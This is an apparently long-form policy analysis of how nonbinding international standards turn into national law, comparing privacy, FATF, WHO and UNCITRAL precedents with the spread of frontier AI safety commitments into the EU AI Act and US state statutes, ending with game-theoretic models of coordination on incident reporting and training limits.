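Outside the OECD, only seven jurisdictions had a privacy law by 1990, and four of those were territories connected with Denmark or the United Kingdom. Greenleaf and Cottier, in *2020 ends a decade of 62 new data privacy laws*, count ten countries worldwide that adopted their first such law in the 1970s and ten in the 1980s, followed by 20, 40 and 62 in the next three decades. If the 1980 Guidelines had strongly encouraged countries to legislate, more should have done so in the 1980s than in the 1970s. The Guidelines may have done more to shape the content of laws than to increase their number.

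### Any law and a close match

Many countries that legislate on the subject of a recommendation adopt only part of it. In 2011, for example, 103 countries had some legal measure related to the WHO code, and 37 had enacted every provision. By 2016, those numbers had risen to 135 and 39, according to Down To Earth.

By March 2024, 43 years after the code was adopted, 146 of 194 countries (75%) had some kind of law implementing it. Of these, 33 (17% of all countries) had laws substantially aligned with the code, 40 had moderately aligned laws, and 73 had enacted only some of its provisions, according to Dairy Business MEA's *WHO report highlights gaps in implementation of Breast-Milk Substitute marketing regulations* (2024). The 33 and the earlier 39 appear to be based on different criteria, so the drop doesn't show that countries weakened their laws.

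The counts for the Model Law include both close and loose copies. Many states left out the provisions on electronic signatures, and UNCITRAL warns readers to check each statute for departures from the text. Such departures were expected. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, explains that a legislature can change the text to meet its own needs.

Greenleaf (2017), in *Global Tables of Data Privacy Laws and Bills (5th Ed 2017)*, describes the survey as covering laws that meet minimum international standards for privacy. But the tables list the United States from 1974, for an act that applies only to government.

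This problem is worse for counts of AI laws, because they don't measure how closely each statute matches the OECD or UNESCO text.

### How the FATF's lists work

The FATF has 39 members and no legal power, but it can make ignoring its recommendations expensive. Its current system of public lists dates from February 2010 and followed a blacklist, begun in 2000, that concentrated on money laundering. Uganda's Financial Intelligence Authority (2025) and FATF's *High risk and other monitored jurisdictions* describe most of the steps in the listing process.

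1. Experts from other countries evaluate the country. They rate its laws against each of the 40 recommendations, and rate how well its system works in 11 areas.
2. Bad enough results trigger a review. A country qualifies if it gets one of the two lowest ratings on 20 or more recommendations, for example, or if its system has low effectiveness in six or more areas. A government in the FATF network can also nominate a country because of a specific threat.
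3. The country has a year under observation to fix the problems.
4. If it makes too little progress, the FATF drafts an action plan with the government. The government makes a high-level political commitment to complete the plan by set dates, and the FATF puts the country on its "grey list".
5. Foreign banks then check payments to and from the country more closely. Some delay payments, charge more or close accounts. The FATF does not order them to do so.
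6. The government reports its progress regularly to a regional group. When it has finished, inspectors visit, and the FATF's members decide by consensus whether to remove the country.

A country that fails to cooperate can move to the blacklist, and the FATF then asks governments to apply extra checks or, in the worst cases, countermeasures. Iran and North Korea were on that list in June 2026, and Myanmar was subject to extra checks, according to *Jurisdictions under increased monitoring* (2026), from New Zealand's Department of Internal Affairs. That month the FATF added Bosnia and Herzegovina and Iraq to the grey list and removed Algeria and Namibia. In the current round of evaluations, countries have three years to correct deficiencies before they automatically face further measures, which can include public criticism (FATF, 2022).

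Banks heed the FATF's list because their own regulators punish them for handling illicit money. Fines for this came to nearly $2 billion in 2021, according to Morse. Banks have to examine risky customers more closely but often can't tell which ones are risky, and the list gives them a simple way to judge by country.

Banks rarely ask for more regulation, but in listed countries they often lobbied for it because they wanted their government to do whatever would get the country off the list. In the Philippines, companies that handle money sent home by workers abroad were important advocates of reform.

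### Evidence that listing changed laws

The number of countries with strong laws against terrorist financing rose from about 20 in 2009 to more than 100 in 2015. The UN Security Council had ordered every state to criminalise terrorist financing in a legally binding resolution in September 2001, but many governments responded with laws that had large gaps. The rapid change came only after the FATF started its list, so the nonbinding standard seems to have achieved more than the binding order because it carried consequences for noncompliance.

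Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, also compared countries that the FATF had listed with those it had not. An unlisted country had about a 25% chance of adopting a strong law within 60 months, while almost every listed country adopted one in that time. Assuming that a country still without such a law had the same chance of adopting one each year, 25% over five years works out to 5.6% a year. Taking "almost every" to mean 95% gives 45% a year, about eight times as high. Morse attributes the difference to pressure from international banks.

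The FATF listed countries because their laws were weak. None of them had a strong terrorist-financing law in 2009, compared with about 20% of the countries it never listed. Governments on the grey list have also promised to act, and some might have passed the laws anyway, so the comparison could exaggerate the effect of listing. But countries with weak laws and few officials would normally be slow, and Germany and Brazil, which the FATF did not list, took longer than many listed countries. It is hard to explain such a large gap between listed and unlisted countries by selection alone.

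Researchers agree less about what listing costs a country. *Do Warnings Change Behavior* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) compared money flows around the date of each listing, accounting for economic conditions. Inflows to listed countries fell by 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP, and only 40–70% of the loss reversed after removal. In earlier work that the paper reviews, Matthew Collin and colleagues found that listed countries received 7–10% fewer payments, with no consistent change in payments sent. Several other studies found little or no effect, and the estimates depend heavily on which countries the researchers include.

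Governments may respond to the economic harm they expect from FATF greylisting even if the actual harm is modest. According to *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (2024), some governments have cited possible economic harm to weaken opposition to new laws, and companies and civil society groups have used the same argument against reluctant governments. An international organisation therefore needs a believable threat, but carrying it out may not have to cause much harm.

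Listing also has limits. FIN-FSA's *International cooperation* reports that after the June 2026 changes, the FATF expressed significant concern about Vietnam's slow progress. Vietnam drafted its AI law in about 15 weeks, so it can legislate fast when it wants to. An action plan can also require inspections and prosecutions, which take longer than passing a statute. The burden falls partly on people who had no say in the matter. Morse notes that some banks have stopped serving poor countries altogether, and that a small state may be forced to adopt laws against financial crimes it rarely sees.

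### Four factors that could speed adoption

The spread of the Model Law in North America is good evidence that a draft statute speeds enactment. In 1999, American and Canadian bodies that write uniform legislation each published an act influenced by the Model Law. By the end of 2001, 38 of the 50 US states had enacted the American version, and 11 of Canada's 13 provinces and territories had enacted the Canadian one. US states had an additional reason to hurry, because a federal law of 2000 let them replace some federal rules by adopting the uniform act, but Canadian provinces were just as quick without that incentive.

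Worldwide, the Model Law became law in at least 18 states in about five years, whereas only four jurisdictions passed their first privacy law in the five years after the OECD Guidelines. Some of that difference comes from timing, since the internet was growing quickly in the late 1990s. UNCITRAL also wrote the Model Law before most countries had any legislation on the subject, so legislators had few existing rules to defend, and hardly anyone loses money when the law recognizes contracts made by email. In December 1996, the UN General Assembly (1996) recommended that states consider the text when writing their laws.

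Drafters also copy statutes when nobody has offered them a model. McNicholas and Crum (2024), in *The Political Economy of Data Protection Laws*, compared the texts of privacy laws statistically and found more near-copies than at any earlier time. Many countries had adopted a simplified EU-style template, but the laws resembled others in the same region more than they resembled the EU's own text. The researchers think emulation explains many of these adoptions better than learning does. If they are right, a country without a privacy law will often copy a neighbour's, whether or not that law has worked.

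Peer review without consequences seems to do fairly little. The FATF evaluated countries for years before 2010, but its reviews alone produced few strong laws on terrorist financing. WHO and UNICEF publish regular reports on how each country has implemented the breast-milk code. The number of countries with some legal measure rose from 135 in 2016 to 136 in 2020, according to UNICEF's *Marketing of breast-milk substitutes* (2020), then to 146 in 2024. But these reports began after most willing countries had acted, so slow growth doesn't prove that the reports were useless. Review probably matters most as a source of credible information that banks, investors or other governments can act on.

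**Penalties and market access.** The FATF's lists are the strongest evidence that penalties and market access affect how fast standards become law, and privacy law is weaker evidence. In 1995 the EU adopted a directive that let personal data leave the EU only for countries with an "adequate level of protection", as *The European General Data Protection Regulation* explains. After that, the number of countries passing their first privacy law each decade roughly doubled, then rose by another half.

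However, market access cannot explain all of the growth. Eleven of the 22 jurisdictions that passed their first law between 1991 and 2000 either belonged to the EU or joined it in 2004, so many of them were carrying out a binding obligation or preparing for one. Few countries outside the EU gained access through an adequacy finding. By early 2015, the EU had found protection adequate in only 11 outside jurisdictions, although 109 jurisdictions had privacy laws. Schwartz (2019) concludes from case studies that the adequacy requirement gave the EU significant leverage in negotiations, but that the EU applied it flexibly and that the substance of EU law also helped it spread. More recently, most of the twelve laws that countries passed between early 2021 and March 2022 drew heavily on the EU's newer privacy regulation, according to *Now 157 Countries* (Greenleaf 2022). China's law of August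 2021 has its own version of the adequacy rule (CNIL's *The European model*).

The breast-milk code has had determined opponents with money at stake. WHO's 2024 status report gives examples of formula manufacturers and distributors interfering with efforts to regulate them, according to the Global Breastfeeding Collective's *Marketing of breast-milk substitutes National implementation of the International Code* (2024). This opposition does not seem to have prevented laws, since 146 countries have one, but it may help explain why so few of the laws are complete. A company that cannot stop a bill can still try to remove the clauses that would cost it the most. No study here isolates that effect, and a shortage of officials or political interest could also produce incomplete laws.

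The FATF may have succeeded partly because it gave banks a reason to support its standards. Banks bear most of the cost of customer checks and would normally resist them. But once foreign banks began avoiding countries on the FATF's list, local banks there had more to lose from weak laws than from strict ones. WHO has no way to give formula companies a similar reason to support its code.

Of the four factors, market costs have the strongest evidence, followed by ready-made text. Apparently, a draft statute makes it easier to pass a law that nobody minds, while a threat to banking or trade can get a government to pass one that powerful companies dislike.

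### From a recommendation to a treaty

Nonbinding standards can also become binding internationally. In May 1994 the OECD adopted a Recommendation that members take steps against companies that bribe foreign officials. In December 1997, 42 months later, OECD members and several other countries signed a convention that requires them to make such bribery a crime.

American law explains much of the speed. The United States had banned its companies from bribing foreign officials in 1977, and American exporters complained that their competitors could still pay bribes. The US tried to negotiate a treaty at the UN in the late 1970s but failed. In the 1990s it pressed the other OECD members, whose companies were the main competitors, and they used the Recommendation to work out exactly what to forbid. A treaty then made sense even to reluctant governments, because a country that banned bribery on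 its own would lose contracts to countries that did not. The Recommendation probably made the convention easier to agree on, but without American pressure the standard might have stayed nonbinding.

The breast-milk code, by contrast, is still nonbinding 45 years after its adoption. In 2025 the World Health Assembly again noted the need to strengthen its implementation, this time because digital marketing has become the dominant form of marketing in many countries (WHO 2025). The companies concerned gained from the absence of strict rules, whereas American exporters had wanted their foreign competitors to face the same ban they did. A UN working group has been trying since 2015 to turn the ideas in the Guiding Principles into a treaty, but ten years of sessions produced no agreement.

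The code's history also fits the argument that soft law can replace a treaty and still lead to national statutes. UNCITRAL's work shows a similar pattern. It followed the Model Law with a convention on electronic contracts in 2005, and 34 of the 88 states on its list have enacted provisions of that convention, which a state can do without joining the treaty.

### Which texts the AI recommendations resemble

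| Text | Draft statute | Review of individual countries | Cost of ignoring the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD privacy Guidelines | No | No | None from the OECD; data transfers from the EU after 1995 |
| WHO code | No, but detailed rules | Regular status reports | None |
| FATF recommendations | No, but detailed requirements | Yes, with ratings | Bank restrictions after listing |
| UNCITRAL Model Law | Yes | No | None |
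| UN Guiding Principles | No | No | None |
| **OECD AI Recommendation** | A definition only | Periodic reports on adherents as a group | None |
| **UNESCO AI Recommendation** | No | Readiness assessments and self-reports | None |

Of the earlier standards, the OECD's privacy Guidelines most resemble its AI Recommendation. In both cases the OECD wrote broad principles when some members already had policies of their own, and the EU later passed a more detailed law that other countries copied. The EU adopted its privacy directive 15 years after the Guidelines, but finished the AI Act only five years after the Recommendation. Countries that want an AI statute to copy have therefore had one much sooner, which could start the rapid phase of adoption earlier.

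The OECD's definition of an AI system is more like the Model Law because drafters can copy it into a bill and few companies object to it.

UNESCO's text has more in common with the Guiding Principles, which also came from a UN body, cover a very wide subject and leave governments to work out the duties. The breast-milk code is a useful parallel for any AI rules that cost large companies money. Neither AI recommendation is much like the FATF's. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a US research group, scores countries each year partly on whether they have endorsed and carried out the OECD's AI principles, but banks have no reason to charge a country more for a low score. The FATF's record after 2010 is therefore a poor guide to how quickly these texts will spread on their own.

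The five older texts are also unrepresentative because they are all prominent enough for people to have studied them. The OECD alone has adopted well over a hundred Recommendations, and hardly any have a worldwide count of matching laws. Researchers and organisations have more reason to count the laws that follow a successful text than to document one that governments forgot. Suppose, hypothetically, that 20 of 100 nonbinding texts lead to many national laws. If researchers count the laws for all 20 successes but only five of the 80 failures, 80% of the texts with a count will be successes, although the true rate is 20%.

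Even the slower histories here, such as that of privacy law, which 13 jurisdictions had in 1985, probably make a typical nonbinding text look more successful than it is. A fairer study would pick Recommendations at random from the OECD's full list, including obscure ones, and check for matching laws after five, ten and twenty years.

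## From voluntary frontier AI commitments to statutes

Since 2023, governments and companies have agreed on several nonbinding texts about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. By the summer of 2026, the EU and three US states had laws that require some of the same things. California enacted the first of the state laws 16 months after a group of companies made voluntary commitments at a summit in Seoul. Australia, by comparison, took more than eight years to pass a law that credits the OECD's privacy Guidelines. But California also had domestic reasons to legislate, and a state legislator had introduced a stricter bill three months before the summit.

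### The texts and who signed them

The G7 governments negotiated a code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI in talks called the Hiroshima process, and endorsed it on 30 October 2023. The code lists eleven actions, including testing models for risks, reporting incidents and disclosing risk management policies. In February 2025 the OECD launched a reporting framework for the code, in which companies answer a common set of questions and the OECD publishes the answers. Reporting is voluntary, so companies that have done little to follow the code can choose not to report.

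Two days after the G7 endorsed its code, 28 countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain, according to Total Telecom's *UK puts AI safety in the spotlight at the AI Seoul Summit*. The governments promised research and cooperation but set no duties for companies. Four developers agreed at the summit to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three had not provided that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*.

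The Seoul summit of May 2024 produced separate texts for leaders, ministers and companies. Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a general declaration, reproduced in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Ministers from 27 countries and the EU aimed to develop shared risk thresholds before the next summit, according to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*.

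Sixteen companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, South Korea's Naver and China's Zhipu.ai, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in France. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), available in AGORA's database of AI policies, contains eight commitments. Companies would set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable and explain how they would keep risks below them. If no safeguard could do that, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

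These promises received little attention at that next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Companies presented their frameworks at hotels elsewhere in the city (RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*). Fifty-eight countries signed the summit's declaration, which called for open, inclusive and ethical AI (The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit*, 2025). The UK refused to sign because it thought the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and neglected national security. The US vice president, JD Vance, warned that too much regulation could hold back the industry (ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*).

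France tried again on 9 November 2026 with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six states and ten companies. A day later, the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine states and nine companies. It added Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK but omitted the company Sakana AI. Only five of the 16 original Seoul companies were on either list: Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Google and Meta did not sign.

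Under the Paris Call, developers should disclose their models' known risks, support outside evaluation "where appropriate", and be able to shut models down, even during training. Signatories also promise to comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. That promise depends on governments having such standards, so the Paris Call partly relies on national law instead of leading to it.

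| Text | Date | Signed or endorsed by | US government | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code of conduct | October 2023 | G7 governments | Yes | No |
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul ministerial statement | May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No |
| Seoul company commitments | May 2024 | 16 companies at first | Not applicable | Not applicable |
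| Paris declaration | February 2025 | 58 countries | No | Yes |
| Paris Call | November 2026 | Nine countries and nine companies | No | No |

Frontier AI companies are still making new voluntary commitments. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that in early December 2026, companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to ten "Dumfries House Principles", which a British foundation drafted after a meeting with King Charles III.

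### Safety frameworks before and after Seoul

In a safety framework, a developer states in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous, how it will test for them, and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published one in September 2023 and OpenAI in December. Google DeepMind followed a few days before the Seoul summit. The Seoul commitments therefore built on an existing practice.

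The Seoul text also drew on commitments made in the United States, another case of reverse influence. It affirms a list of best practices, such as outside testing and safeguards for "proprietary and unreleased model weights" (the numbers a model learns in training). The list closely follows the voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from American companies in July 2023.

The Seoul commitments seem to have led more companies to publish frameworks. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, compares 12 companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of these were new when METR updated its analysis, and seven of the nine came from companies that had signed in Seoul without having a framework: Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI. Several published theirs within days of the Paris summit, which was the deadline. IBM and Samsung, which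 had also signed, published similar documents in response. Some of these companies might have written a framework anyway, but the timing is hard to explain without the Seoul commitments.

The companies' safety frameworks were weaker than their promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers and found a median of 18%. A company that adopted every leading practice already in use at its competitors would score 54%. Many commitments were too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company had kept them. Seoul's thresholds for intolerable risk could do little to restrain a company if nobody could tell when it had crossed one.

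### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, and stricter ones for those that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Article 55 requires providers of these models to test them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft.

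The companies' Seoul commitments cannot have produced these duties. EU negotiators agreed on the duties in December 2023, and the Council of the EU gave the AI Act its final approval on 21 May 2024, the day the commitments came out.

The EU added the published framework to its rules later, through a code of practice. Article 56 of the AI Act provides for codes that explain how providers can meet their duties under the Act. Independent experts drafted the code for general-purpose AI with input from companies and others, and the European Commission published it in July 2025, 13 months after the Seoul summit. Under its safety chapter, developers of the riskiest models are expected to write a framework, set acceptable levels of risk, and send the framework to the EU's AI Office. They need to publish a summary only if doing so helps assess or reduce the risks.

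Signing the code is voluntary. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. But a company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show how it does so. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The code is nonbinding but gets most of its force from a statute, and no OECD or UNESCO recommendation has such statutory backing.

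The Seoul summit may have influenced the code, because by early 2025 the drafters could consult a dozen company frameworks, most written after the summit. But the Act already required companies to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and a written plan is an obvious way to do that. The EU would probably have asked for something similar without Seoul, though the drafters might have had fewer examples to draw on.

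### California's SB 53

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. It was the first state law specifically about frontier AI safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and puts its heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue.

These large developers must write, publish and follow a framework for "catastrophic risk". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) has the full definition. The risk must be that a model contributes materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do so in one of three ways:

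- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escaping the control of its developer or user.

California's definition goes beyond the Seoul text, which doesn't define "severe risks". It sets how much harm counts as a catastrophe but leaves each company to decide which abilities would make a model capable of causing one.

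SB 53 lists ten subjects that a framework must address, and eight have a counterpart in the Seoul commitments. Both texts cover thresholds, safeguards, deployment decisions, outside evaluators, security for unreleased weights, internal governance, industry standards and updates. Companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to explain changes publicly, and SB 53 similarly requires companies to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change. The two subjects without a clear counterpart are responding to safety incidents and managing risks from a company's internal use of its models.

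### How New York and Illinois copied California

New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025, before California's SB 53 became law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that the legislature amend it to resemble SB 53 more closely, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. The amendment replaced much of the original text with language from California's law (MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*).

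The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) claims that New York leads the world in AI innovation, in nearly the same words California's legislature had used about California. It also reuses California's definition of AI, which contains much of the OECD's wording.

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315. Its definitions, thresholds and structure closely track those of the California and New York laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The main addition is an annual independent audit, which starts in 2028 and has no equivalent in either state (Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*).

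The table compares the main provisions.

| Provision | Seoul | EU Act and code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish | Send to the AI Office; publish a summary if needed | Publish and follow | Publish and follow | Publish and follow |
| Who sets risk thresholds | Company, with outside input | Company, under the code | Company | Company | Company |
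| Stopping | Don't develop or deploy if risks stay above thresholds | Under the code, proceed only if the company finds the risks acceptable | No general duty | No general duty | No general duty |
| Deadline for incident reports | None | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in danger | 72 hours |
| Outside checks | "As appropriate" | Outside evaluation in many cases | Describe any use of third parties | Describe any use of third parties | Annual audit from 2028 |
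| Maximum penalty | None | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Takes effect | Not applicable | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Complete months after Seoul | 0 | 13 (code) | 16 | 18 | 25 |

California's SB 53 was less than three months old when Hochul signed the RAISE Act, and a little over nine months old when Illinois enacted SB 315. Once one state had a working statute, others could copy it much faster than California had written it. Newsom had encouraged copying by calling SB 53 a blueprint for other states. The three laws are closer to one case of voluntary commitments becoming law than to three, so counting them separately would exaggerate how often this happens.

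A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly would have drawn on EU law by accepting a company's safety protocol if the company agreed to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU AI Act. The version Illinois enacted relied on California's wording instead.

### Whether Seoul led to SB 53

The resemblance between California's SB 53 and the earlier Seoul commitments does not show that California worked from the Seoul text. Most of SB 53's framework provisions match the Seoul commitments, and both texts use the phrase "unreleased model weights". But the White House had already used that phrase in 2023, and company policies cover most of the same subjects. A drafter who had read only those policies could have produced a very similar list of provisions.

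SB 53 names only domestic sources. Its opening findings credit the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, a group of experts that Newsom had asked to study frontier AI, and mention its report. They also note that the major developers had "voluntarily established the creation, use, and publication of frontier AI frameworks" as a best practice, but that not all were reporting enough. Neither these findings nor New York's mention Seoul, though New York's repeat the passage about voluntary frameworks almost word for word.

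The order of events is stronger evidence. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, before the Seoul summit. Even its first version would have required developers to write a safety protocol and be able to shut their models down. The legislature passed a revised bill that summer, but Newsom vetoed it in September. One of his reasons, according to CIO Dive, was that it overlooked smaller developers. Wiener's SB 53 also puts its heaviest duties on large companies, which suggests that Newsom signed it more for its lighter requirements than for any change in which companies it covered.

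When SB 53 was introduced in January 2025, it did not include the duty to publish frameworks. Wiener added that duty in July, a few weeks after the working group recommended more transparency in its final report. The timing suggests that the report was the immediate cause.

California would very probably have required safety frameworks without the Seoul commitments, because its legislature had already passed a bill requiring something similar. The commitments probably contributed indirectly. By 2025 many large developers had frameworks, partly because of Seoul, so a duty to publish one required little extra work from them, and legislators could describe it as normal practice. That may have made SB 53 easier to pass than SB 1047. A committee analysis or a draft that cited the commitments as the source of a clause would be good evidence that they had more influence.

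The governments that hosted the early summits had promoted the commitments, so their own laws are a further test of whether the commitments led to legislation. The UK hosted the Bletchley summit and co-hosted the Seoul summit, but still relies on voluntary cooperation from developers. South Korea passed safety duties for large models seven months after the Seoul summit, but its AI bills dated from 2020 and the EU had already written similar rules. Neither case suggests that the commitments were enough to produce a law.

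### Which promises became duties

Of the voluntary commitments, the one to publish information became a legal duty most completely. Large developers in California must publish a framework and a report on each new frontier model, including a summary of its catastrophic risks. They face a penalty if they make materially false or misleading statements about those risks or don't follow their own framework. They can redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe what they removed and why.

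Incident reporting also became law, but probably not because of the Seoul summit, where companies promised only to "work toward information sharing". The Hiroshima code had already called for companies to report incidents, and EU negotiators had agreed on a reporting duty for the riskiest models five months before Seoul. Under the New York State Assembly text, a developer must report a critical incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has occurred. Illinois developers must report to both the state emergency agency and the attorney general, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026).

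Independent audits took longer to become law. SB 1047 and early drafts of the RAISE Act included them, but SB 53 and the final RAISE Act did not. Illinois then enacted an audit requirement. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from disclosure to verification. However, the auditors only check whether a company complies with the law, which includes following the company's own framework. If that framework sets a high threshold for danger, the company could pass the audit and still release a risky model.

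Ministers in Seoul set a goal of shared risk limits, but governments have not turned it into law. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports that the OECD then ran an expert survey and a public consultation on thresholds. Companies still choose their own limits, and Stanciuc points out that the Paris Call contains no shared ones.

Legislators in California and New York passed bills that included stopping conditions. California's SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. New York's RAISE Act had a similar ban when the legislature passed it, but the amendments that Governor Hochul negotiated removed it. Those amendments also cut the act's maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

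The EU code comes closest to a stopping rule. Companies that sign it agree to proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, by criteria they largely set themselves. SB 53 also gives some legal force to a company's own promises. A developer whose framework commits it to pause training when a model reaches a certain capability can be penalized for continuing. But the developer can change the framework first and publish its reasons up to 30 days later, and a $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any developer large enough to face it.

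Promises that were easy for companies to keep became binding more readily than burdensome ones, as theories of soft law would predict. Publishing an existing document takes a company almost no effort, whereas delaying a new model could drive away customers and investors.

### Federal attempts to override the state laws

All three US laws are state laws, which Congress could override. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove that provision. On 11 December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and calling for a federal law to replace them. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later.

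*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley, describes the act as in tension with the administration's effort to replace a patchwork of state laws with one federal law. Despite that effort, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, saying that Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation but had been unwilling, according to Dougherty (2026) in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*.

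California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and the state can let developers meet its incident-reporting rules by following an equivalent federal standard. A federal statute could therefore make these duties national or end them without replacing them. Until Congress acts, the United States rejects both Paris texts while three of its states enforce, or are about to enforce, some of the ideas in them.

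### China and the United States

China's government signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 and the Paris declaration in February 2025, but did not join the Seoul ministerial statement or the Paris Call. It has therefore endorsed broad principles more readily than plans for shared risk thresholds or common evaluations. The Bletchley Declaration is the only text in the first table that both China and the United States signed. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions on the Paris Call, but the United States did not sign it.

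China issued its own principles in October 2023. Its Global AI Governance Initiative called for AI to remain under human control and for the United Nations to have a larger role. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the official American account of their meeting. The two governments held further talks on AI in the autumn of 2026.

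There is little sign that the Seoul commitments changed the law in China. Zhipu.ai signed them but is not among the 12 companies whose policies METR compared. The binding rules Chinese regulators have imposed on AI, including the labelling rules of March 2025, concern the content AI systems produce. They do not require a developer to publish the point at which it would consider a model too dangerous to release.

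## What soft law could do for frontier AI coordination, and how soon

A nonbinding text needs no enforcement if governments gain nothing by ignoring it. Such a text could get countries to use a shared form for AI incident reports, since a government gains nothing by designing its own when every other country uses the same one. But a government might gain a great deal by letting its companies train more powerful models while rival countries hold theirs back, so a nonbinding text would do little to limit training unless governments could also check on each other or punish violations.

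### Shared report forms and limits on training

Suppose two countries each choose between form A and form B for companies' incident reports. In each cell of the table, Country 1's payoff comes first. The numbers are illustrative.

| | Country 2 uses form A | Country 2 uses form B |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 uses form A** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **Country 1 uses form B** | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

When two countries each choose between reporting forms A and B, they face what game theorists call a coordination game. If both use the same form, either one loses two points of payoff by switching alone, because companies must then write two kinds of report and officials can't easily compare them. Form A is therefore the better choice for a country that thinks the other is more than 50% likely to use it. A text that recommends form A can create that expectation without any legal force.

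The text is less effective once countries have their own laws. If Country 1 already uses form B and changing its law would take one point off its payoff, it should switch to form A only if it is more than 75% sure that Country 2 uses form A. If the change would take off two points or more, it has no reason to switch. This is already starting to happen with incident reporting, where California, New York and the EU have set different deadlines.

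UN Secretary-General António Guterres makes a similar argument about testing. In a speech reported in Islands Business' *AI governance redefined to make human oversight count*, he said that a patchwork of rules raises costs and weakens safety, whereas agreement on how to test AI systems makes countries' rules work together.

Limits on training have different payoffs.

| | Country 2 limits training | Country 2 does not |
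|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 limits training** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Country 1 does not** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Country 1 and Country 2 face a prisoner's dilemma. Each gains a point by not limiting training, whatever the other does, so neither limits it and both get 2 points. Both would have gotten 3 if they had limited training together. A nonbinding text barely changes these payoffs, since a government that breaks it suffers only some embarrassment.

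A penalty can make complying the better choice for Country 1. Suppose inspectors catch a violation with probability d, and the violator then loses P points. Country 1 does better by complying if 4 − dP is less than 3, so dP must be more than 1. The penalty must exceed 2 points if inspectors catch half of all violations, and 10 points if they catch one in ten.

Verification can also work without a formal penalty if each country would respond to a violation by dropping its own limits. Let w be the weight a government gives to each year compared with the year before, and n the number of years before the other country notices a violation. A country that violates gets 4 points a year until then and 2 a year afterwards, while a country that complies gets 3 every year. Complying is at least as good as violating if wⁿ ≥ 1/2. If w is 0.8, the other country must notice within three years; if w is 0.6,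 it must notice within one year. A government that expects the next year or two to decide the race gives later years little weight, so the threat of retaliation hardly deters it.

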